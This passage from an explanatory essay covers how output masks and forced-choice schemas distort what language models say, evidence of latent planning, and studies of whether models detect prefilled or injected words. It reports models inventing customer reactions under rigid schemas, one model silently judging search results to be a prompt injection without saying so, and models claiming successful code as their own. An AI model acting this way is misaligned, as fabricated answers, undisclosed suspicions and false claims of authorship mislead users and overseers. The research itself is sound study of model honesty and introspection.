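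The option to decline helped much less with the nine models with openly available weights, which still invented a reaction in 60 to 100 percent of replies. They had also done so in 65 to 100 percent of their prose replies, so giving them the option could restore little honesty. The main exception is the smaller Gemma 4 model, which invented a reaction in 65 percent of prose replies and 92 percent of JSON replies, even with the option to decline, so the form seems to have made it less cautious.

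Usman also gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form asked for the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list with no option for missing information, and for a representative quotation, which could be any text. In all 20 replies, the model chose a mood, such as "frustrated", but it never invented a quotation and instead wrote things like "no quote available". Each reply therefore contained a claim about the customer's mood and an admission that there was nothing to base it on.

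These forms were format requests, so the models could still break them. Claude Haiku did so all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, so its score in the last column is zero. On the support tickets, Claude Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status field that reported insufficient data. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction from long documents, notes that models working from a prompt can also skip a difficult field or leave it empty, and that an enforced schema removes this freedom.

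Usman tested real masks, but only on five open models. The models invented reactions in 98 to 100 percent of replies when the mask didn't let them decline, and in 100 percent when it did. Across about 200 replies, no model used "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in any of the three fields that described people's reactions. Two models did so 12 times in a less important field. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where using it would leave the question unanswered. A simpler explanation is that the models were already unlikely to decline, since all five had invented reactions in at least 82 percent of their prose replies.

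No model in the study both declined reliably in prose and ran under a mask. A mask would probably change little for GPT-5.5, because it already complied with the form every time. But a mask would make Haiku's refusals impossible. Haiku would have to pick a mood from the list, and its answer would look just like an honest reading of the replies.

### Lists with no right answer

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics problems and told models to write "ABSTAIN" if no valid option remained. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. Nine models still chose a wrong option in 9.9 to 52.2 percent of cases.

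Some of those errors could come from problems the model couldn't solve, so Kim and Jung also counted only the problems each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. The rate was still 10.2 percent for GPT-5, 19.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5 percent for GPT-4.1-nano. In many of these cases the model could presumably work out the right answer but chose an option that contradicted it. But it might have found the right answer earlier by eliminating the other options, which doesn't work when the right one is missing. Larger penalties barely changed the results. Clearer instructions had more effect, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate from 31.2 to 9.1 percent.

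Users can't reliably tell from a model's confidence that none of its options is correct. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos and found that they were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed as before. They gave almost no probability to "None of the above". Some new commercial systems, called decision models, return only probabilities over a list of options. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three of them lists with no correct option. Two answered every list, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the model and the dataset.

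### What a forced ranking can reveal

The argument against treating forced output as evidence of belief is that an answer is evidence of a view only if the model would have been less likely to give it without holding that view. If a mask permits only two answers, the model will give one of them whether or not it holds either view.

Defenders of forced choice can reply that the ranking of the options comes from the model, which gave "yes" one and a half times the probability of "no" before the mask was applied. People who say they have no idea which of two cities is larger often guess better than chance when made to choose, so a forced choice can reveal knowledge that a free answer would not.

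Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found one example where this holds and one where it fails. In both, the permitted answers had almost no probability before rescaling. The researchers measured each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the successful case, three Qwen3 models had to judge whether their own answers to factual questions were true. The models were about to write something else, so "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. The ratio between these tiny probabilities still predicted which answers were correct, with an average AUC of 0.86 on trivia questions and 0.66 on MMLU.

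In the other case, the models had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted exam question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but they started to answer the exam question instead. The forced ranking of the five numbers had an average AUC of 0.49. When the researchers prefilled the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. The earlier ranking was useless because the software read it while the model was answering a different question. Low feasible mass was a warning sign in both cases, but only a comparison with the right answers could distinguish them.

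A ranking can also come from the order of the options. Munot gave the decision models lists of five identical options, which should each get 20 percent of the picks. Liquid d1 picked the first copy at least 97 percent of the time. When a list had one correct option, moving it from first to tenth place changed that model's accuracy by at most 4 points. Since order had a large effect only when the options were identical, changing the order is an easy way to find out whether a forced choice reflects a preference.

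For values, a similar check is to let the model say it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values such as privacy and truthfulness, then compared the resulting rankings with the models' forced choices in moral dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the first task, they did so between 48 and 100 percent of the time. The remaining comparisons matched the forced choices much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. So forced choices seem to follow the preferences a model states when it could have stayed neutral. But nearly every model stated such a preference in only a minority of comparisons, and a forced answer doesn't show whether it reflects one.

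Masks can give the best results when the allowed answers cover everything the model might need to say. In *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), ten models predicted how particular people had answered political surveys. Across 32 million simulated answers, combining a mask with instructions that explained the format generally matched the real answers best, slightly ahead of having the model write free text and then sort it into the options. For the larger models, these two methods were about equally stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the options. Reading the first token's probabilities was much less stable. But the models were predicting other people's answers, and the options always included the answer the person had given.

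### Choosing and asserting

Even a reliable ranking doesn't turn a forced choice into an assertion. Asserting something means presenting it as true, normally when you could have said something else or nothing. A student who has to answer every question on an exam may tick B only because C looks worse. The tick is some evidence of what the student knows, but we wouldn't accuse the student of lying if B turned out to be false.

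By this standard, if the model would have written "You do" and the mask forces "yes", then "yes" is as much the model's own claim as anything it writes freely. If it would have written "Usually, but not for short stays", "yes" reflects its leaning, but the claim that there are no exceptions comes from the schema. If it would have written that it couldn't tell, "yes" is a guess that looks like an answer only because of the format.

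A schema with an "unknown" option makes the other options more meaningful if the model actually uses it. GPT-5.5 used that option for every unanswerable post and ticket, and it filled in the form correctly when Usman supplied the transcript of the call. If it chose "frustrated" when it could have chosen "insufficient evidence", that would be good evidence that something in the ticket supported that answer. The same choice from Mistral 7B would mean very little, because Mistral never used the "unknown" option.

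## Does a model represent words before it produces them?

A mask that forces "yes" can suppress "it depends" only if the network's hidden states already contain the hedge in some form. Researchers have found several kinds of evidence about upcoming words in hidden states, and they don't all show the same thing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uses the word "accountant" to distinguish them. Suppose a model has written "She keeps the company's books, so she must be" and will continue with "an accountant". The forward pass gives "an" a high score, as it would any likely next word. The hidden state may also contain detectable information about "accountant", and that information may or may not be what makes the model write "an" instead of "a". The study counts a representation as planning only if it causes the later word and also shapes the words that lead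 up to it. To show this, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the earlier word changes too.

### Reading a few words ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read upcoming tokens from a single hidden state in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" already carried information about "York".

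Their best method moved that hidden state into an unrelated run of the model. They gave GPT-J ten artificial tokens, tuned for the purpose, and replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from "in". Nothing else in the new prompt concerned New York, so if the model produced "New York City", the information must have come from the moved state. To test for "York", they also supplied the word "New".

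This method recovered the second token ahead in more than 48 percent of cases. Guessing each token from the one before it, such as "York" after "New", was right 20.1 percent of the time. A simple linear formula applied to the hidden state beat that baseline by much less, so the method probably succeeded partly because GPT-J's own layers processed the state further after the transplant. The method worked best on states from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer.

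The method was much more accurate when the text was predictable. It found the token after the next one 26 percent of the time when GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time when that probability was above 90 percent. In the yes/no example, "It" had a probability of 0.70, in a range where the method was right 77 percent of the time. A current chat model could differ, but this figure makes it plausible that "depends" is often readable when the mask forbids "It".

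The evidence doesn't extend much further into the reply. Pal and colleagues looked no more than three tokens beyond the next one. They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

### Prepared for later or just useful now

A hidden state can contain information about a later word without the network having prepared for that word. In a report of a trial, for example, representing the topic as "law" helps to predict the next word and many later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this the breadcrumbs explanation. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the network computes something for use at a later position even though it doesn't help with the current token.

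Training could produce pre-caching because attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones. If the model predicts the fiftieth token badly, training can change what it computes at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues removed this influence with what they called myopic training, in which each position learns only from errors in its own prediction. If a myopic model predicts text as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model can't be gaining much from pre-caching.

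The first task was designed to reward pre-caching. A small model read a series of random numbers and had to return either the current number or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, with the choice made at random. Calculating sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes later sums much easier. When the model always had to return the sum, its error was 0.0074 with ordinary training and 1.26 with myopic training, which was no better than answering zero every time. Ordinary training still produced pre-caching when the model needed the sum at only one position in a hundred, with an error of 0.096 compared with 1.10 for myopic training.

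On ordinary language, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found little sign of pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, though it became more important in larger models such as Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It used linear maps trained to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the hidden states of Google's Gemma 2, then checked which features the maps relied on. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to some property of the text. Pre-cached features contributed less than features that helped with the next token. Averages over ordinary text could still miss planning that happens only occasionally, such as when a model writes verse.

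Breadcrumbs are present when the mask acts, regardless of why training produced them. But a representation of "law" that helps predict the next word may fit hundreds of sentences about a trial, so finding it doesn't show that the model has selected one of them.

### Before the first word of a reply

Some properties of a response are easier to predict than its words. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the hidden states from which a model produces the first token of its response. The probes could predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, before the model had written any of it.

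The study treats any prediction better than a trivial one as evidence of planning, which is a low standard. A probe could estimate length by recognising the type of question, since requests for a story usually get longer replies than requests for a country's capital. Prompts that leave the topic open provide stronger evidence. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that chat models largely settle on the topic of their reply to such prompts before producing its first token.

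An answer can also influence the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues, who biased models towards a wrong answer and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify it. The paper argues that the model must have represented the suggested answer before it wrote the reasoning. But the bias might instead have affected each step a little, without the model settling on an answer at the start. In either case, a mask that blocked this reasoning wouldn't necessarily block the answer.

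### A rhyme chosen before the line

A rhyming couplet is a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has to fit both the rhyme and the sentence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completed one. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had trained a second network to imitate Haiku's internal computation using features that people can interpret, such as a particular word or rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the middle of the second line changed as well. Haiku wrote wording that suited "habit" instead of leading up to a comparison with "like".

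The researchers could also insert a word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added features for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. In the rabbit couplet, changing the features at positions other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

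Masking "rabbit" at the output, by contrast, would leave the features at the line break unchanged, because the network doesn't receive the mask as input. If the software always picked the most likely token, Haiku would still write "His hunger was like a starving", and the mask would first take effect at the last word, where Haiku would have to finish a line that leads up to "rabbit" with something else. The researchers didn't try this, but it follows from how masks work. The mask would block a word that the network had represented since before the line began and that had already shaped most of the line.

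Masking "rabbit" might not keep the animal out of the poem, either. In one of the examples with "rabbit" inserted, the line ended with "a timid hare". The features seem to represent the animal as well as the word, so a model that can't write "rabbit" may use a near-synonym. If the mask forbade only "starving", the features at the line break would still favour "rabbit", and the model could write it after a different adjective.

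The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always plan a word in advance.

### Words the model could say but doesn't

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked more generally for words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Their study, also from Anthropic, mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the fact that a small change to a hidden state in a middle layer alters the network's final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They measured these effects over a thousand prompts and averaged them to get one matrix J for each layer:

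J = average of ∂(final hidden state, here or later) / ∂(hidden state at this layer)

Applying J to a hidden state h estimates what that state would contribute to the final layer in a typical context. The model's usual output matrix W then turns the result into a probability for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W × normalised(J × h))

The logit lens, which *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* used to study Hindi prompts, is the same calculation without J. Averaging over many prompts picks out representations that generally make the model more likely to say a word, rather than ones that happened to lead to it in a particular text. About 25 such words are typically active at any position in the middle layers, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

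Gurnee and colleagues tested what these representations do by replacing one word's representation with another's and leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

| Task | Original output | Swap | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | 8 | spider → ant | 6 |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "night" | "coming fight" | fight → light | "morning light" |
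| Give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small" | Chinese for "big" | English "big" → "long" | Chinese for "long" |
| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Gabriel García Márquez | Spanish → French | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish text | Spanish → French | Spanish text |

In the first row, "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the model uses it to get from one to the other. Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one. The swap changed the model's top choice to the answer for the new word in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

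The couplet meets the strict definition of planning because replacing "fight" with "light" changed an earlier word in the line from "coming" to "morning". In the Chinese example, the swap shows that an English word in the middle layers helped determine the Chinese output. The Hindi results had shown only that Latin-script tokens ranked highly in those layers. A mask that allowed only Chinese characters would leave the English word in those layers.

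Other tests checked whether these words were active in the model when it didn't need to say them. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" was the lens's top word in several layers halfway through "crookedly". When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

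The unsaid words can also be judgements. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results about Anthropic, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply omitted the results and didn't mention any suspicion. In another test, researchers told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about a subject such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden subject still appeared in the lens output in nearly every trial. "Damn" appeared in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but they acknowledge that the instruction itself might have produced the word.

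A mask could therefore block a word that is already active in the network. Someone who saw only the copied sentence would have no reason to suspect that "orange" was active, and someone who saw only a forced "yes" might have no reason to suspect that "depends" was.

However, the model doesn't need these representations for everything it writes. In the last row of the table, swapping "Spanish" for "French" had no effect on the language of the continuation. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active words at each position across a range of layers, except those the model was about to output. Sonnet still did about as well on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification, but with the most extensive removal, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero.

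The method detects only words that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" shows up as two unrelated entries. It also doesn't show how the words it lists are related, so finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the network has connected them in the thought that a spider has eight legs. The model also seems to have little room for unrelated content. When it read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were detectable at any one point, and only one or two in any single layer.

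Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the interventions on Claude because its weights aren't public. They can try the method on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one.

### Models that don't plan, or don't plan far

Other models plan less than Claude appears to. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increased with size. The models that planned had features for "accountant" that led them to write "an" instead of "a", but the 4-billion and 8-billion versions had only the beginnings of this mechanism. In a closely related study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, removing these features changed the models' output. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

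Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that models can represent a coming rhyme without using that information to produce it. They tested more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families on rhyming couplets. In all three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. They then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

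Masking the rhyme word would therefore do different things in different models. In Gemma-3-27B, it would block a word that the network had prepared at the line break. In the other models, a researcher using a probe might conclude that the same thing had happened, but the network would be computing the rhyme some other way.

By contrast, *What's the plan?* reports that researchers can change a rhyme or an answer in many models by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states. But steering may create a plan the model wouldn't have formed by itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found that steering could bring out some planning in couplets, and more in larger models, even though those models rarely planned far ahead unaided. So steering can show that a model is able to write towards a word, but not that it normally does.

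How far ahead a model represents its output also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' internal computation into short codes and measured how much the codes revealed about each later token. For strings generated from a formal grammar, the codes mostly held information about the next few tokens. They held much more about later tokens when the task was to find a path through a network, where an early wrong turn can make the destination unreachable.

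### How much of "It depends" could be there?

These experiments narrow down what a grammar mask could be blocking, although none of them applied one to the model. When the software forbids "It", the network may already represent "depends", or that the topic is visas and that it lacks the information to answer. A mask could even block the answer to a short calculation that the network has already finished. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues found that 21, then 42, then 49 ranked first in the lens output at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, all before the model wrote anything.

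The hidden states may include something about nationality, but the full written explanation, "It depends on your nationality and how long you plan to stay", would have to come from later forward passes, which haven't run.

This remains true if the software always picks the most likely token. The weights and the prompt then determine the whole reply in advance, but only in the way that 1 and 7 determine the hundredth decimal place of 1/7, which still has to be calculated.

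On longer problems, models rely on the steps they write out. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the active words from Sonnet's middle layers, its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working than if it had to answer directly. They suggest that the written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise hold internally. If a mask blocks the first word of such a solution, the network may already represent the topic, the method or a likely answer, but it hasn't yet worked through most of the steps that the text would have recorded.

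## Can a model tell that its words were imposed on it?

If a model can later compare a forced "yes" with what it was about to write, some of what the network represented earlier must have persisted after the masked step, so it was more than a score that the software discarded.

A model doesn't need a stored state to spot an odd word, though. It could reread the conversation and work out that "yes" was an unlikely reply, just as a different model could. To tell whether a model is using a stored state or rereading, researchers have to change the earlier hidden states without changing the text and see whether the model's judgment of its own words changes. Two studies did this in 2026, both using prefills, where someone else writes part of the model's turn, rather than masks.

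### An accidental "bread"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt gave the model a short sentence and asked what word it thought about while reading. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

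He then repeated the test with the same text but changed the model's hidden states. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. In a step he calls concept injection, he added this vector to the hidden states at the sentence that came before the prefilled word. The model now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread". In two examples, Claude Opus 4.1 also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, and in one of them it then backed away from that explanation.

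Injecting a vector for some other random word had less effect than injecting one for the prefilled word, so the change didn't come just from disturbing the network. Timing also mattered. When Lindsey injected the concept after the prefill, during the question about whether the word was an accident, Opus 4.1 disowned the word as often as it did without the injection.

Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, denials dropped most in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and dropped less in many of the other models. Lindsey compared the models using the layer and injection strength that produced the largest drop in each. With so many settings and only 50 trials, chance alone would produce some drop, so the small drops in the weaker models are little evidence of a real effect.

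Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word in its reply against its earlier prediction of that word. Attention could do this by matching the word against the keys stored at earlier positions. But the prompt asked what the sentence brought to mind, and injecting "bread" there may have made the sentence seem related to bread. "Bread" would then be a sensible answer even if the model had never been about to give it. In a separate test, models could copy a sentence exactly while naming a concept injected into it, so accurate copying doesn't rule out this explanation.

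Lindsey describes a range of possible mechanisms, from rereading the raw text to consulting a finished prediction. The injection worked best slightly past the middle layer, which could fit several of these. Whichever is right, the model's verdict depended on hidden states from before the prefill, and the text alone can't explain why the verdict changed. He also stresses that models don't encounter injected concepts in normal use, that he tried only one or a few prompts per experiment, and that models fail at such tasks more often than not.

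### Told not to think about aquariums

The same study tested whether models can keep a word out of their hidden states. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. He measured how closely the hidden states matched the vector for that word. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. But even when told not to, most models still represented it above the baseline for unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same with their lens.

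The result was similar when he replaced the instruction with an incentive, such as "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded". But the difference was much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase, as in "I don't often think about aquariums".

In these tests, the prompt itself contained the forbidden word. Lindsey points out that attention probably carries some trace of earlier words forward regardless of the instruction. A mask leaves no such trace, because the network never receives the list of forbidden tokens. A model whose mask blocks "aquariums" would represent aquariums only if the rest of the text led it to do so.

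In the older Claude 3 models, the word was still above baseline in the last layer, while in Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. This matters because a mask acts only on the scores that the last layer produces. If a word is active in the middle layers but fades before the end, it would have stayed out of the text even without a mask.

### A topic settled in advance

The second study, by Asvin G. and Lindsey, mostly used Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. On all eight, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than those of the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Since the chat model's topic hardly varied between runs, the prompt must have largely determined it before the first token.

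They then tested what happens when the reply starts on another topic. They took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's own answer to "Describe haggis" and placed it after the open prompt about food. For comparison, they also left it after "Describe haggis", where it belonged. They measured the model's uncertainty over the rest of the reply by its entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain, and it rises as the probability spreads out. In the yes/no example, the entropy is 0.87 nats before masking.

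In all eight domains, the chat model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open prompt. It had written the words itself, but they didn't fit the topic it would normally have chosen. The base model showed the opposite pattern, probably because naming haggis narrows what can follow. So the chat model's extra uncertainty doesn't seem to come only from the open prompt being vaguer.

### Swapping the stored prompt

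Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama to state explicitly whether researchers had written the start of its reply, and told it the chance was 50 percent. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer and end with "PREFILLED" or "NOT PREFILLED". The researchers then replaced the user prompt's keys and values in the KV cache with those from a different prompt, without changing the words of the reply.

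| Start of the reply to "Think of a food" | Prompt swapped into the cache | Usual verdict | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choice of food | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
| "Haggis is", supplied by the researchers | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The first kind of swap produced false alarms in all eight domains, though in three of them it didn't work if it began at the first token of the reply. The researchers tried the second kind in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave "PREFILLED" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After it, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

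The swap worked even when the researchers waited until the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then, the cache already held the answer's hidden states, computed with the original prompt. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored prompt only when it has to judge that answer.

Llama's stated reasons are less reliable. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone." Its instructions were to look for changes in style. But the swap could reverse a verdict without changing the reply's style, so style can't be the whole reason.

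These swaps are weaker evidence for a stored intention than they appear, because they replaced the whole question along with any planned topic the model had represented. Once the cache holds "Describe haggis", a reply about pizza no longer answers the question, while "Haggis is" begins to answer it. The model could have reached its new verdict by comparing the reply with the question, without using a stored plan. Lindsey's injection is more specific because it adds one concept and leaves the rest of the question in place.

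### Surprise without a report

A model can also react to an imposed word without reporting it. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying surprise to a text and measured how the model's entropy changed at the next step. The change roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the token's surprise, H and H′ are the entropy before and after it, and a and β are fitted constants. Tokens the model samples itself have an average surprise of H, so S − H measures how much more surprising a token is than the model's own choices are on average. More surprising tokens left the model less certain about what came next. The researchers also found directions in Llama's hidden states that track surprise. Steering along them raised or lowered entropy, so the representation affects the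 output.

This helps explain why chat models continue their own text more confidently. When five chat models read replies written by all five, each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The difference in entropy was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

The model's explicit verdict on whether a word was its own uses a different mechanism. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the cache swap into the part along the surprise and entropy directions and the rest. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore become less certain after an imposed word and still describe the word as its own.

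### How often newer models notice

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on low-stakes preferences, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on their location, and never identified its own text as someone else's. With the strongest prompting they tried, it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning.

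Much of a model's ability to tell that its words were imposed may come from reading the text as an outsider would. In controlled tests, a mismatch in style mainly influenced whether a model reported a prefill. In transcripts of longer tasks, Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in some messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding attempt as their own if it had succeeded.

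A mask leaves fewer clues of this kind. Every token in a masked reply comes from the model's own list of candidates, and the text doesn't contain another writer's style. A poorly designed mask can still produce odd spacing or strange wording, but any attentive reader could notice these too.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

If a model reported that a mask had stopped it from writing "it depends", it might have detected something unusual and guessed the rest. This criticism comes from research on another of Lindsey's tests, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" into their hidden states and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 both reported the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

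Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

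The timing of the guesses supports the same view. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while the right ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but for injections at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly first and gets the concept later, because the continuing injection pushes it towards related words. They compare this to a theory by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

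Some of the detection may not be real either. At one setting, injected concepts also led Qwen to claim 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3 percent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often there than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of those reports. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

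In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features that push the model to answer "No" by default. A very large number of earlier features respond to injections in different directions, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the suppressed gate values into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time.

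This is good evidence that detection is more than a bias towards "Yes", but it also supports part of the criticism. Different concepts activate different early features, but these all feed into a common set of gates, so the signal for reporting an injection can lose information about which concept caused it. Macar and colleagues also found that naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

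Some evidence suggests that information about the concept does survive. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, though the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With that prompt, the model's choice of concept carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take 3.17 bits, so the model did better than guessing but was far from accurate. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the model more likely to name the concept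 without recognising it as injected.

The criticism applies less directly to prefills. Lindsey's models accepted "bread" more readily after an injection of "bread" than after an injection of another word, so their judgment depended on which word was injected. But detecting that a word doesn't match an earlier state is easier than identifying that state. A model might correctly say that it didn't choose a forced "yes" and still be wrong about what it would have written.

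### How much a mask gives away

Lindsey chose his prefilled words at random, so the models had probably given most of them almost no chance. A masked reply contains only tokens that the model could have chosen. In the yes/no example, "yes" had a probability of 0.06, so its surprise is −ln 0.06, or about 2.8 nats. A word with a probability of one in a million would have a surprise of about 13.8 nats.

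The 2.8 nats have two sources. The mask contributes ln(1/α), where α is the feasible mass, and the draw between the permitted tokens contributes the rest:

−ln 0.06 = ln(1/0.10) − ln 0.60 = 2.30 + 0.51

Here "yes" is more than three times as surprising as the model's own choices would be on average (2.8 nats compared with an entropy of 0.87). By the straight-line formula, the model should be less certain after "yes" than after "It". Most of the surprise would come where the mask removed a likely token, because the model would continue naturally from whatever it was forced to write.

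Surprise can't prove that there was a mask, however, because a free "yes" leaves the same hidden states as a forced one. Suppose the software applies the mask in half of all runs. Masked runs give "yes" 60 percent of the time and unmasked runs 6 percent, so about 91 percent of "yes" replies come from masked runs. The ratio of the two rates is always 1/α (here 10), for "no" as well as "yes". Even a model with perfect access to its earlier states couldn't improve on these odds. If α were 0.9, only about 53 percent of "yes" or "no" replies would come from masked runs, and the model could do little better than guess at random.

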